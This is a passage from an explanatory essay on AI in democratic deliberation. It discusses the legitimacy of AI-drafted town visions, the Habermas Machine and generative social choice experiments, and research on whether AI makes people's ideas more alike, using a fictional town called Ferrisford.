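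This matters most to the people who lose. After a majority vote, they can see that the other side had more votes. Lazar and Manuali argue that if a language model decides which statement best represents the town, the losing side has no clear rule to inspect and can't be sure that nobody manipulated the model. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) likewise argues that nobody can feasibly replicate the computation behind a model's output, which could undermine legitimacy when the stakes are high. The paper still considers language models potentially very useful for tasks such as translation.

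The argument from replication is weaker than it looks. A town that uses a model anyone can download, and keeps the exact version, prompt and settings, can usually produce the same text again. This helps show that nobody altered the draft, but it doesn't explain the draft's choices, such as why it favours homes. People can't retrace a human drafter's thoughts either, but they can question her and compare her draft with her notes.

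A town can do something similar with an AI draft. Zaghouani (2026), in *Cultural Adaptation in Large Language Models for Political Discourse*, recommends that readers be able to trace a model's output back to its source passages. He also argues that people can challenge a system effectively only if some institution has clear authority to change it. Ferrisford could link each sentence of the draft to the residents' answers behind it, and the planner could sign the document. Someone who noticed that the draft left out the ferry would know whom to call. But the planner would need enough time and knowledge to answer properly. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, thinks democratic institutions currently lack the capacity to govern deliberation that uses AI.

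### How good the result is

Suppose a model writes a better vision than the residents of a river town would have written, because it takes account of flood risk and of what hundreds of other river towns have tried. Estlund (2007), in *Democratic Authority*, argues that being right is not enough to give anyone authority, and calls the mistake of inferring authority from expertise the "expert/boss fallacy". Authority, for Estlund, is the moral power to require other people to do things, and knowing what should be done does not give anyone that power: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor knows more about medicine than a patient, but the doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent.

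Estlund accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do, but he argues that political power needs a justification that every reasonable point of view can accept. He excludes some objections, such as those of people who think their race should rule the others. But reasonable people will often disagree about who the experts are, and their disagreement prevents expertise from conferring authority, even if the doubters are mistaken. In a 2006 essay for Cato Unbound, he uses this argument against giving economists extra votes. Residents could doubt a language model at least as reasonably as they could doubt economists, if only because a company with its own interests trained it.

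One possible reply comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who, as *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) explains, thinks an authority is legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. People don't have to understand how it reaches its conclusions, but they need to be able to assess its track record. This could justify relying on a flood forecast, but it gives little support for relying on a model to draft visions, because Ferrisford would have to wait until 2050 to see how a single one turned out.

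Another reply, from *Estlund on Epistocracy*, is that Estlund's argument doesn't rule out every way of giving experts more say. But *Authority and Expertise* raises a different objection to rule by experts, that citizens in a diverse society may have no reason to adopt a policy of obeying experts, or may have reason to obey different ones. If everyone in Ferrisford asked the AI model they trusted most, the town would probably have several visions and no agreed way to choose between them.

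In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) argue that no collective will exists independently of the procedure for finding it. A poll, a vote and an AI summary could each give a reasonable but different picture of the same town. On this view, a council can't deny deferring to a model's opinion by saying that the model only measured what the town wants. Revel and Pénigaud therefore compare AI summaries to compasses, which suggest directions without fixing a route. They would use the summaries to help people find common ground and reconsider their own views, but they warn against using them to make binding decisions or to justify decisions that politicians have already made.

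Estlund still thinks the quality of decisions matters. If only fairness counted, a town could settle everything by flipping a coin, which treats everyone equally by giving no one any influence. He compares democracy to a jury trial instead. People should normally respect a jury's verdict even when it is wrong, partly because evidence, cross-examination and discussion make trials much more reliable than chance. He argues that democratic decisions have authority for a similar reason. They come from a procedure that tends to do better than chance, and better than any other procedure acceptable from every reasonable point of view.

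This leaves AI a large role. If a model helps residents hear from people who were absent, notice a flood risk or find a mistake in the housing figures, the residents are more likely to decide well, and everyone else has more reason to accept their decision. Estlund's objection applies when a council tells residents to accept a vision because the model is more likely to be right.

### Keeping AI at arm's length from formal decisions

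Lazar and Manuali take a middle position. They assess four uses of language models in democracy (summarising, combining opinions, representing people and facilitating discussion) against six values, including equal standing, participation and compromise between competing interests. They conclude that language models should be kept well away from formal decision-making but can strengthen the informal public sphere, where people look for information, form groups and hold leaders to account. For example, a model could explain a planning document to someone who struggles with the national language, or help residents find out what their neighbours think. Enríquez and colleagues endorse this division.

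Lazar and Manuali argue mainly that a method for settling conflicts has to be fair, simple, secure, transparent and open to challenge. A majority vote with protections for minorities and basic rights can meet these conditions, but they doubt that a language model ever will. They also question the promising results of experiments in which AI drafts statements that people with different views endorse. Participants usually had little at stake, which made it easier to be open-minded, and they may have approved some statements because these were vague.

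They also doubt that a lack of imagination holds democratic politics back. They are probably right about the riverside, where everyone already knows the main options and disagrees about which to choose. Their argument is less convincing for a vision of 2050, since many residents may never have tried to picture the town that far ahead. A model's suggestions could therefore be both more useful and more influential for a vision than for an ordinary policy dispute.

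The philosopher Jürgen Habermas describes two tracks of public discussion. In the formal track, institutions such as parliaments and courts make decisions. The informal track, which includes newspapers, associations and conversations in cafés, produces ideas that help set the formal agenda. It isn't obvious which track a vision of a good future belongs to. Landemore argues that the Great National Debate added a third track between the two, in which citizens deliberate in an organised way about the agenda without making the final decisions.

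A town vision fits best in this third track. It doesn't require anyone to do anything, but if the council follows the Maine handbook and bases its comprehensive plan on the vision, the vision will have helped shape the rules under which the council votes on the student flats proposed in 2035. Lazar and Manuali admit that there is no sharp boundary between formal and informal, and advise AI researchers to favour tools that improve informal discussion over tools that replace institutions.

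The best way to apply their position is to separate drafting a vision from adopting it. During drafting, a model can reasonably ask questions, summarise answers and suggest competing versions. People should then decide which priorities go into the text and vote on it themselves. The more a vision constrains later decisions, the more care they need to take. If Ferrisford's planners could refuse permission for a building that conflicted with the vision, a sentence putting homes before a park would work almost like a law.

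### The same paragraph adopted in three ways

Suppose the model reads four thousand survey answers and drafts this paragraph: "In 2050 the old mill site is a neighbourhood of 400 homes, mostly for young families. A public path follows the river, and the engine house contains small workshops."

In one version, the paragraph is on page 31 of a document that the councillors approve late at night without reading. They have the legal power to do this because voters elected them, and the survey gave residents some input. The plan may be good, but no councillor can give a reason when a supporter of the park asks why there should be 400 homes. The councillors remain partly accountable because voters can remove them at the next election, but nobody can explain or defend the choice before then. The vote also has little authority on Estlund's account, because the council did none of the thinking that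 makes a democratic procedure better than chance. The same would be true if a consultant had written the paragraph, except that the council could call the consultant back to explain it.

In another version, fifty residents chosen by lot spend three evenings on the paragraph. They can see the survey answers behind each sentence, and they hear from the former mill workers and a campaign for the park. They cut the number of homes to 250, turn the path into a narrow park, and publish their reasons along with the objections of eleven members who wanted a larger park. This process is much better because identifiable people considered the alternatives and can explain their choice, and the result is probably better too.

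Most of this gain would remain if the assembly had studied the paragraph just as carefully and kept every word. The text would be identical to the one the council adopted unread, but people with the power to reject it would have found reasons to keep it. But it would be harder to tell whether they agreed with the draft or had just failed to think of alternatives. Enríquez and colleagues recommend offering several options because a single recommendation can anchor people's judgement, so the assembly should start with two or three competing paragraphs. Even then, only fifty people would take part, none of them elected, and the council would have to adopt their text in a public vote.

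In the last version, the council puts the model's original paragraph to a referendum, and 55% of voters approve it. This does the most for participation, since every voter has an equal say and the losers can see why they lost. It also addresses Estlund's question, because the paragraph's authority comes from the voters rather than from the quality of the model's judgment. However, Landemore notes that people often see a referendum as less legitimate, or not legitimate at all, when fewer than half of voters take part.

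A referendum does less for deliberation, because people may argue about the paragraph during the campaign but can only vote yes or no. Someone who wants the homes but would prefer a café to the workshops can't vote for that. The officials' instructions and the model's output have already determined which combination of homes, path and workshops the town votes on.

An assembly can revise a text before a referendum, which combines the advantages of both. Ireland did something like this with abortion, without AI. In 2017 a citizens' assembly recommended changing the law, and about two-thirds of voters agreed in a referendum the next year, close to the proportion in the assembly. For a town vision, a referendum may not be worth the cost. A public council vote after the assembly would probably be enough, as long as residents can still revise the vision later.

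## Methods and experiments in which AI drafts a group's common statement

Researchers have built AI systems that draft statements for a group from its members' opinions, and have tested them with several thousand people. An AI mediator tries to write one statement that the whole group can accept. Other systems write a slate, a short list of statements that together represent the group even if they contradict each other. Ferrisford's council could use either kind of system for the riverside, but it would get very different documents.

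### How the Habermas Machine works

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) introduced the Habermas Machine in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They named it after Jürgen Habermas because he proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement. The system, whose participants never talk to each other, copies caucus mediation, in which a mediator meets everyone privately before proposing something they might all accept.

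Suppose five Ferrisford residents consider whether the town should build homes on the mill site. The procedure takes about fifteen minutes:

1. Each resident has five minutes to write an opinion in private, in 10 to 200 words.
2. A language model reads the five opinions and writes sixteen candidate statements.
3. A second, smaller model uses each resident's opinion to predict how that resident would rank the sixteen.
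4. The system treats these predicted rankings as ballots and works out which statement would win.
5. The system repeats this to produce several winners. The residents rank them, and their real votes decide which becomes the group's statement.
6. Each resident writes a private critique of that statement. The system drafts revised statements that take the critiques into account, the residents rank those, and finally they choose between the best first version and the best revised one.

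Sixteen drafts from one model will include near-copies. In an ordinary vote, three similar drafts in favour of housing could split the vote and let a less popular draft win. The machine avoids this by using the Schulze method, which compares the drafts two at a time. A draft that beats every other draft wins. If none does, because A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the method compares how strong the wins are along each chain.

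The researchers built both models from Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model, and trained them on data from 2,473 earlier participants. In their tests, this specialised system did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger general model that they had only given instructions. Chinchilla and Gemini 1.5 Pro are now old, and a current model might do better without special training. But a council that pastes its residents' answers into a chatbot skips the simulated election, which Tessler and Evans report did the most to win participants' endorsement.

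### The 2024 results

In total, 5,734 UK adults took part. To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly picked one member of each to act as mediator. They trained the mediators to write good group statements and paid them a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Each group saw one statement from its mediator and one from the machine, and participants preferred the machine's 56% of the time.

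The machine's statements were longer than the human mediators' (about 126 words against 105), but participants still endorsed them more strongly when the researchers allowed for length. Outside raters found them clearer and better at capturing the majority's view, but saw no difference in whether they summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. The machine did somewhat better than motivated amateurs, but nobody tested it against professional mediators. Tessler and colleagues emphasised its speed more than this advantage. It wrote a statement in seconds, while the human mediators needed several minutes, so it could serve far more groups.

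The critiques improved the statements. Participants preferred the revised version about two thirds of the time. They might have liked the later text more only because they had put work into it, so the researchers ran another experiment in which 245 people all wrote critiques. They ranked statements that used their critiques above statements that ignored them.

Groups also became less divided. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the two sides' shares of a group, so a group split four to one scores 60 points. Average agreement rose by about eight points, and in one set of groups the share that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%. In a comparison experiment, 372 people read and rated each other's opinions instead of the machine's statements, and their groups became no less divided.

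This comparison shows that the mediated statements had an effect that reading other people's opinions did not. It doesn't show that the machine works better than a conversation, because the people in the comparison experiment didn't talk to each other either. Groups also seemed to converge similarly when they preferred the human mediator's statement, so the procedure may matter more than the AI.

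The researchers placed every opinion and statement on a scale between a plain "yes" and a plain "no" to the question, to see how the machine treated dissent. People in the minority made up 29% of divided groups on average, and their opinions had 29% of the weight in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the first statement tends to please the majority, which prompts the minority to criticise it. People still moved towards the majority more often than away from it, with the majority growing in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%.

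The last test was a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, whom the Sortition Foundation recruited to match the UK population. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks and didn't hear the expert evidence that assemblies usually hear. The other results also held in this assembly. On several of the nine questions, groups that had worked separately shifted their views in the same direction. Support rose from 39% to 51% for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country and from 60% to 75% for reducing the number of people in prison, while views on Brexit didn't change.

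If groups move in the same direction, the machine may be pushing them that way. The researchers checked whether people moved further when the machine's statements leaned to one side of the group's opinions, and found no evidence of this. The check considered only which side a statement took, so it could miss a statement that took the middle position but gave one side's best arguments. Every group in the assembly used the machine, so the results also can't show how people's opinions would have changed if they had talked to each other instead.

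Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx propose a way to judge such shifts. Their DeliberationBench compares the influence of language models with changes of opinion in Deliberative Polls, in which a representative sample of people receives balanced information and discusses an issue. In their experiment, 4,088 Americans discussed 65 policy proposals with six leading models, and the models substantially influenced their views. A model's influence is easier to defend if it moves people in the same direction as informed discussion usually does. But this standard would be hard to apply to a town's vision such as Ferrisford's, because no one has polled its residents before and after they discussed what the town should be like in 2050.

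### Agreement without conversation

Henrik Skaug Sætra, who works on the philosophy and ethics of technology, argues in BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* that a process without human interaction isn't deliberation. People may endorse a statement because its wording suits everybody, while the tensions between them remain. High ratings therefore don't show that people reasoned together. To find out, researchers would have to measure whether participants came to understand and respect their opponents. Sætra also thinks the disagreements and emotional reactions in a real conversation are useful because they help people see what others value.

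Tessler and Evans accept that private mediation offers little chance to build trust or empathy, but they say that people who write in private feel less pressure to say what others want to hear. In surveys after the 2024 experiments, participants mostly felt they had influenced the outcome and often said they had learned about other viewpoints. Tessler and Evans also point out that decisions affect many people who have no part in making them, and that a process that can include more of these people may be worth some loss of personal contact. They consider it an open question whether groups need that contact to write a good proposal and then carry it out.

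The surveys address part of Sætra's objection. They suggest that participants learned what others thought, but not that they took each other's reasons seriously. Personal contact probably matters more in Ferrisford than among strangers on an online panel, because the people who want homes and those who want a park will still be neighbours after the council decides, and some of them will have to work together on whatever it builds.

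In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández (2025) finds that the machine is built on a very narrow idea of deliberation. The design overemphasizes agreement, confines participation to a private space and, by dividing deliberation into separate steps, limits people to writing and rating opinions. Palomo Hernández concludes that this gives people a secondary role in a process that ought to support them.

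Tessler and Evans reply to the charge about agreement by saying that common ground can be a statement of what the group agrees and disagrees on, not only a shared conviction. Such a statement gives the group an agenda for its next discussion. They also say that the machine's statements are proposals for people to criticise, change or reject, and that such a system should not make binding policy.

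This is a good description of how a town should use an AI mediator. It fits the 2024 system less well, because the researchers trained it to win endorsement, and Lazar and Manuali's worry about vague statements applies to it. The other two complaints are easier for a town to address. Ferrisford could have residents write their opinions at home, then bring them together to argue about the machine's draft.

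### Trust in the machine

In a letter to *Science* in May 2025, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg suggested that participants may have trusted the Habermas Machine because it seemed objective. According to MINT's summary, *Letter in Science (2025)*, this trust may come from misunderstanding the choices behind the system, such as how it ranks statements and how its developers tuned the models. For example, a Ferrisford resident might accept a sentence because a computer has no stake in the riverside, without knowing that a different voting rule would have produced another sentence.

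Tessler and Evans worry more about the opposite problem, that people will distrust an algorithm even when it works well. They suggest that organisers explain how the system works, show participants how it predicted they would rank the statements, and let them correct the predictions. This would help with both problems. If the system predicted that a resident who wants the park would support housing, for example, seeing the mistake would give her a reason to doubt that the system is objective.

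Researchers could test the objection directly by showing people identical statements and telling some readers that a person wrote them. Landes and colleagues found that such labels made no difference for moral advice, but they may matter for a statement about one's own town.

A newer experiment gives some support to Cohen and Kugelberg's concern. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), Parisi, Thain and colleagues had 879 people, in groups of three, decide in a live text chat how to divide a donation between charities. The donations were real and totaled $7,200. In the first study, 204 people worked with one of three leading language models as facilitator. In the second, 675 people had either a model that followed one of several strategies or no facilitator.

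The facilitators didn't significantly increase agreement in either study, but participants consistently preferred having one, mainly because they said it made the discussion more inclusive. Yet neither the surveys nor the transcripts showed that people took part more equally, and Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion". Some facilitators also changed the share of money that particular charities received by up to 5.5 percentage points. Participants trusted the process more in the conditions where the facilitators had this influence.

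These results show that participants' approval is poor evidence that a process is fair. They don't contradict the 2024 results, because the AI's role and the group's task were both different. Here the AI facilitated a chat in which people divided money, whereas in 2024 it drafted statements for people to agree on. If Ferrisford's residents called an AI-run discussion inclusive, the council should still count who spoke and compare the result with that of a group without AI.

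Another experiment could help separate the effects of different uses of AI. *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes?*, by Jäske, Kulha and colleagues, describes a trial in Finland in spring 2026 with about 400 university students, who deliberated about AI in higher education. Its two-by-two design varies whether participants use AI to learn about the topic and whether they use it to bring different viewpoints together. The researchers measure knowledge, attitudes and trust, and ask participants how good they found the discussion and its outcome. The abstract doesn't give results. If AI helped people learn but didn't help them combine their views, a town would have a reason to use it before a meeting and leave the drafting to residents.

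### How to choose a representative slate

*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that turns a large number of written opinions into a slate of statements, so a group can keep its disagreements in view instead of having to agree on one text. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, usually deals with a fixed list of options. In this method, a language model can write new options, and an algorithm chooses among them so that every large enough subgroup with a shared view gets some representation. According to *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025), it was the only method at the time with a provable guarantee of this kind.

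The guarantee is called balanced justified representation. Suppose *n* people need a slate of *k* statements, and each person would give any possible statement a score for how well it captures their view. A fair share is *n/k* people per statement, rounded up or down if necessary. The slate meets the guarantee if there is a way to assign every person to one statement on it, with a fair share of people for each, so that no group of people, statement *a* and score *t* satisfy all three of these conditions:

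- the group has at least *n/k* members;
- every member would give *a* a score of *t* or more;
- every member gives their assigned statement a score below *t*.

The guarantee means that if a group is large enough to deserve a statement and its members could agree on one, they are not all left with worse statements. The statement *a* can be anything that anybody could write, so the guarantee is much stronger than one that covers only a list of drafts. It is weaker in another way, because it is met even if only one member of the group has a statement that scores *t* or more.

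The algorithm builds the slate one statement at a time:

1. Look at everyone who does not yet have a statement. Find the statement that a fair share of them would score most highly, judging each statement by the lowest score within that share.
2. Add it to the slate and assign it to the fair share of people who score it highest.
3. Set those people aside and repeat until the slate has *k* statements.

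This greedy algorithm takes the best available option at each step and never revises earlier choices. The proof that it works starts with any large enough group whose members would all rate the same statement at least *t*. At the start of the first round in which the algorithm assigns a statement to any of them, the whole group is still unassigned, so the algorithm could choose their shared statement. It chooses one that scores at least as well with a fair share of people, so any member who gets it rates it at least *t*, and the guarantee requires only one such member.

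### Nine residents and three statements

Suppose nine people are discussing the fields around Ferrisford's station. Six want growth, three of them mainly for the homes and three for the jobs. The other three want to keep the farmland. On a scale from 0 to 6, they would score four possible statements like this:

| Statement | Three who want homes | Three who want jobs | Three who want farmland |
|---|---|---|---|
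| "Build 1,500 homes near the station." | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| "Bring new employers to the station area." | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| "Keep every field as farmland." | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| "Grow in harmony with our countryside." | 3 | 3 | 3 |

For a slate of three statements, a fair share is three people. In the first round, the statements about homes, jobs and farmland tie, because each would get a score of 6 from three people. The algorithm can break the tie in any way, so suppose it picks the statement about homes and assigns it to the three people who want homes most. It then adds the statements about jobs and farmland in the next two rounds. Everyone ends up with a statement they score at 6, and growth gets two of the three statements because two thirds of the group want it.

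A slate of statements about homes, jobs and "harmony" would break the guarantee, because the three farmland supporters are a fair share and would all give 6 to a statement about keeping the fields, but none of them would give more than 3 to anything on the slate. A slate with one statement about homes and two about farmland would also break it. Only three of the six people who want growth could have the statement about homes. The other three would have to take a farmland statement, which they score at 0, although they would all give at least 4 to the one about jobs.

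If the group could have only one statement, the choice would depend on the voting rule. A rule that protects the least satisfied person would choose "harmony", because nobody scores it below 3, but planners couldn't tell from it whether to build on the fields. The Schulze method would choose "jobs", which beats each of the others by six votes to three. That statement is clear, but it leaves out the views of the farmland supporters.

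A good mediator might find something better, such as "Build on the old railway yard and protect the fields by law." If everyone gave this a 5, the Schulze method would choose it, because it would beat each of the others by at least six votes to three. The slate would not include it, because each statement on the slate gets a 6 from three people. So a slate can miss a compromise that everybody would have been happy with.

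Fish and colleagues designed it to favour specific statements in this way because they want a slate to show how opinion is distributed. Rules that add up each person's scores for the whole slate can reward vagueness. In their example, two people each give 3 to their own favourite statement and 0 to the other person's, and both give 2 to each of two vague statements. Each person's total is 4 for the vague pair and 3 for the specific pair, so a rule based on totals selects the vague pair.

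### What the guarantee assumes of the model

The proof assumes that a language model can perfectly predict the score any participant would give to any statement, and that it can find the best possible statement for a set of people. No model can do either, so Fish and colleagues tested how close GPT-4o came. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. Given two cases that participants had rated differently, it predicted the right order 87% of the time. It was good at writing a statement for people with similar views but bad at picking out those people from a larger group, so the researchers used other software to group them first.

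They also showed that when there are too many opinions for a model to read at once, the algorithm can very probably meet the representation guarantee by reading random samples, if the opinions have patterns. Opinions usually do, since people who agree about homes often agree about roads. The size of the samples doesn't depend on how many people take part. If the opinions had no pattern, no efficient method that reads only a small part of them at a time could guarantee representation.

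In August 2024 the researchers tried the method on abortion policy. A sample of 100 Americans answered questions online, and the system turned their answers into five statements. Three supported abortion rights, one opposed abortion, and one expressed discomfort but supported legal abortion in cases of special hardship. Another 100 people then rated the statements. The researchers assigned twenty people to each statement to maximize the average rating, and 84 of the 100 said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally".

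A simpler approach did nearly as well. When the researchers gave GPT-4o all the answers and asked it for five representative statements, 78 people chose one of the top two ratings. Much of the success may come from offering five statements instead of one. The algorithm has a clearer advantage when someone challenges the result, because a council can explain the rule behind the slate and let people check it. For important decisions, Fish and colleagues recommend such a check, in which participants vote on each other's statements as well as on the slate. The organisers would adopt the slate only if none of those statements showed that it had left out a group that deserved a statement.

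*Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), the successor to the first paper, extended the guarantee to models that make mistakes, with the guarantee weakening gradually as the errors grow. If every predicted score is within one point of the truth and the model writes perfect statements, a large enough group can miss out by at most two points. If the model finds statements with only half as many supporters as the best one would have, a group may need to be twice as large to guarantee its representation. The paper also proves that no algorithm could do much better with such a model.

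The other change limits the total number of words instead of the number of statements. If nine people hold one view and one person holds the opposite view, two statements of equal length would make the two views look equally common. Under the new rule, the larger group gets nine tenths of the words.

Boehmer and colleagues tried this on reviews of medicines and on suggestions for improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. For the Bowling Green test, they picked 41 people whose suggestions overlapped and allowed the slate 164 words, four per person. The slate scored 3.54 on a six-point scale, against 3.06 for a slate from a single request to GPT-4o. But GPT-4o itself gave the scores, using different instructions, and no resident rated either slate. The slates were also repetitive. One on a contraceptive pill contained two statements that the pill "works well" after the first side effects.

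### One statement or a slate

A slate is better for finding out what residents want, while a single statement is better for the council to adopt. Ferrisford's council could first publish a slate from the survey, to show everyone that some people want a park and others want homes, and then use a mediator to look for a compromise. If it prints the slate next to the final text, readers can see who gave something up.

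A slate doesn't protect very small groups, though. With four thousand survey answers and five statements, the guarantee covers only groups of at least 800. The roughly forty people who want the mill's jobs back would need a slate of 100 statements, and the eleven who asked for the ferry would need 364. A word limit has much the same effect. In a 500-word slate, the mill's supporters could claim five words and the ferry's supporters one. Proportional representation is fair to these groups given their size, but a council that wants unusual ideas has to look for them separately.

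The 2024 experiments with an AI mediator used groups of about five. Tessler and Evans warn that a system that seeks endorsement from a very large group might produce short, bland statements. They suggest splitting 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of ten. The AI would find common ground at each table, then among groups of ten tables, and finally among the ten results. People could inspect the statements at every stage, which would make it easier to find where an idea was dropped. But nobody has shown that an idea with one supporter at each of a few tables would survive three rounds of compromise.

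### From policy questions to visions

The researchers chose the questions that participants answered in the 2024 experiments. They wrote 175 examples, had a language model generate 10,000 more, and removed the unsuitable ones. Most of the questions in the virtual assembly had two recognisable sides, such as whether to make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country. People who write a vision have to decide for themselves which questions to ask. If the council asks only about homes and a park on the riverside, a mediator can find common ground on those without the ferry ever being discussed.

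The measure of how the machine treats dissent also depends on those two sides, because it places each opinion between "yes" and "no". Someone who wants Ferrisford to be quieter, or to have a ferry, isn't at either end of a scale about housing. Researchers would need another way to check whether a vision included such hopes. Fish and colleagues' method is easier to adapt, since it needs only a score for how well a statement captures a person's view. But its guarantee assumes that each statement is a complete viewpoint, and a resident's picture of 2050 may cover schools, flooding and the town square.

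The wording of the rating question also matters more for a vision. Tessler and colleagues asked participants whether they personally agreed with a statement, while Fish and colleagues asked how well a statement captured the person's viewpoint. Almost anyone can agree that Ferrisford should be green and lively, but a resident who has written two paragraphs about the mill would probably give that statement a low score for capturing their viewpoint. A council that tests drafts on residents should use Fish and colleagues' question.

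Residents may also be less sincere than the participants were. Someone who owns land next to the mill has a reason to exaggerate their opinion or get friends to send in the same one. The Habermas Machine assumes people are sincere, and Tessler and Evans list dishonest input and real political conflict among the problems researchers still have to study.

These experiments also did not track how a statement was used in later decisions, where a vision has to be useful. Researchers could test this without waiting until 2050 by giving some residents a consensus statement and others a slate, then asking both groups whether the text supports a plan for student flats and a small park. If people who had all endorsed "green, lively and open to all" gave opposite answers, their agreement would not help the planners much.

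## Experiments on whether AI makes ideas more alike

A slate or a compromise can only draw on the ideas that residents bring. If residents all use the same model to come up with ideas, each may bring a better one, but the council may have fewer distinct ideas to choose from. Most experiments on this use stories, essays, metaphors or inventions, so they provide only indirect evidence about visions of a good future.

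### How researchers measure sameness

To compare many ideas at once, researchers use software that turns each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that works like a position on a map. Texts with similar meanings end up close together. In *IDEAFix*, Carichon, Sharma and colleagues (2026) define the diversity of a set of ideas as the average distance between every pair of them.

Suppose three Ferrisford residents each propose a use for the mill site, first alone and then with a model's help, and a panel rates the ideas out of 10:

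| Resident | Idea without AI | Rating | Idea with AI | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A boatbuilding school | 5 | A riverside skills hub with a boat workshop | 7 |
| Second | Allotments and a henhouse | 4 | A riverside food hub with shared gardens | 7 |
| Third | A ballroom overlooking the water | 6 | A riverside culture hub with a dance floor | 8 |

Every idea has improved, and the average rating has risen from 5 to 7.3. But if the distances between the ideas were 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 before and are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 now, diversity has fallen from 0.8 to 0.3. Each resident has a good reason to use the model again, and none of them can see the loss without comparing all the ideas.

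Some researchers instead measure how far each idea lies from the average position of all the others. Both measures have the same weaknesses. Nonsense gets a high diversity score, and the software may place "homes for locals" and "homes for newcomers" close together, although residents would care a lot about the difference.

Dhingra (2026) argues in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* that the value of diversity depends on the task. Ten residents who ask how often the mill site floods should all get the same answer, but identical answers are a problem if they ask what the site could become.

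### People who write with AI

Early experiments found the same pattern as the example. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Doshi and Hauser in which readers rated stories as more creative when the writers had used AI, but those stories were also more similar to each other. Anderson, Shah and Kreminski found in the same year that ideas people produced with ChatGPT were similar to each other. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026), by Inoshita, Omura and colleagues, explains that individual users had more ideas than before, but the model suggested similar ones to different people.

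Padmakumar and He had people write argumentative essays alone, with a basic language model, or with InstructGPT, which its developers had trained further on human feedback. The essays written with InstructGPT were more alike. This suggests that training a model towards the answers people prefer is one cause of the similarity.

A toy-design task gave the most extreme result. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that when Meincke and colleagues (2025) reanalysed an earlier experiment, only 6% of the ideas from ChatGPT were unique in meaning, compared with 100% of the ideas from people working without it. The other tasks in that experiment showed smaller losses of diversity.

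*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) points out that in most of this research, a person is responsible for the whole task while AI makes suggestions. Newer experiments vary which parts of the task the person and the AI do, which is more useful to a council deciding where in the process to use a model.

Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, asked 644 people to come up with metaphors, such as one for sitting through their most boring class, and briefly explain them. Some people worked alone. Others first saw five metaphors with explanations from GPT-4o, which they could use, change or ignore. The rest came up with their own metaphors and got AI suggestions only for the explanations.

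People who saw AI metaphors wrote metaphors that were clearly more alike than those of people who worked alone. People who got AI help only with the explanations wrote metaphors about as varied as those of people who worked alone. But when Dong and Yakura compared whole answers, they found that the answers within each AI group were more alike than those written without AI. Help with the explanations left the ideas varied but pushed the writing towards a common style. Ferrisford could probably let a model polish the sentences of its vision without losing ideas, but the text might sound like other towns' visions.

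About half the participants weren't native English speakers, and without AI their metaphors were more varied than those of the native speakers. When AI supplied the metaphors, the researchers could no longer detect this difference. Among people who used AI, those who worked in their own language and had the AI translate the result produced the most varied metaphors. This last finding is only suggestive, because participants chose the language themselves. Still, it gives a council another reason to let residents answer in the language they think in and translate the answers afterwards.

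The experiment also shows why people might keep asking for AI ideas. A panel of 351 people, who didn't know which answers involved AI, gave higher ratings for aptness and explanation when AI had supplied ideas. Novelty ratings also rose among native speakers, but mostly for the weakest metaphors. AI helped the best metaphors least, and a town may care more about its few best ideas than about the average.

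How the AI helps also matters. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel, 2025), 486 people in Britain thought of new uses for car features such as cameras and sensors. GPT-4.1 rewrote some participants' ideas. It gave others facts and comparisons from other fields, then asked questions to help them develop an idea themselves. Experts from a car manufacturer rated both groups' ideas above those of people who worked without AI, and rated the rewritten ideas highest.

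Compared with their first attempts, people's ideas were more alike after the rewriting and less alike after the questions. One participant first proposed using car cameras for video calls, then turned the idea into a system for detecting threats after the model mentioned that such cameras can work in infrared.

In a sample of 20 conversations from each group, Maier and colleagues found that nine in ten people who got a rewrite accepted it without developing it further, while most of those who got questions worked substantially on their ideas. The people who got questions also felt more strongly that the ideas were theirs. A second experiment, in which 640 people invented products for students, led to the same conclusions.

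Participants found questions from the AI more demanding than a rewrite, so a resident coming off a night shift may prefer to let the model finish the sentence. When the AI made suggestions instead of asking questions, people's ideas became slightly more alike. People who could use an ordinary chatbot however they liked had ideas as varied as those of people who were asked questions, but their ideas were no better than those of people without AI.

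The wording of a request can also affect how alike the results are. Inoshita and colleagues had GPT-5-mini rewrite 1,375 student essays with three different instructions, then had GPT-5 score the structure of every version. Under all three instructions, the scores for how well the essays held together lost 68% to 78% of their variance, a measure of how widely scores are spread. The variance in scores for depth of argument fell by about half when the researchers asked the model simply to improve the essay or to rewrite it in its own way, but rose by 89% when they asked for a stronger argument with counterarguments.

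These figures describe scores, so they can't show whether the essays came to argue the same things. Two essays that each cover three viewpoints could get the same score without sharing any. No students took part in the rewriting, and a model from the same company judged the results. Even so, planners should expect asking a model to "improve" residents' answers to have a different effect from asking it to strengthen each resident's own argument.

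### Evidence against narrowing

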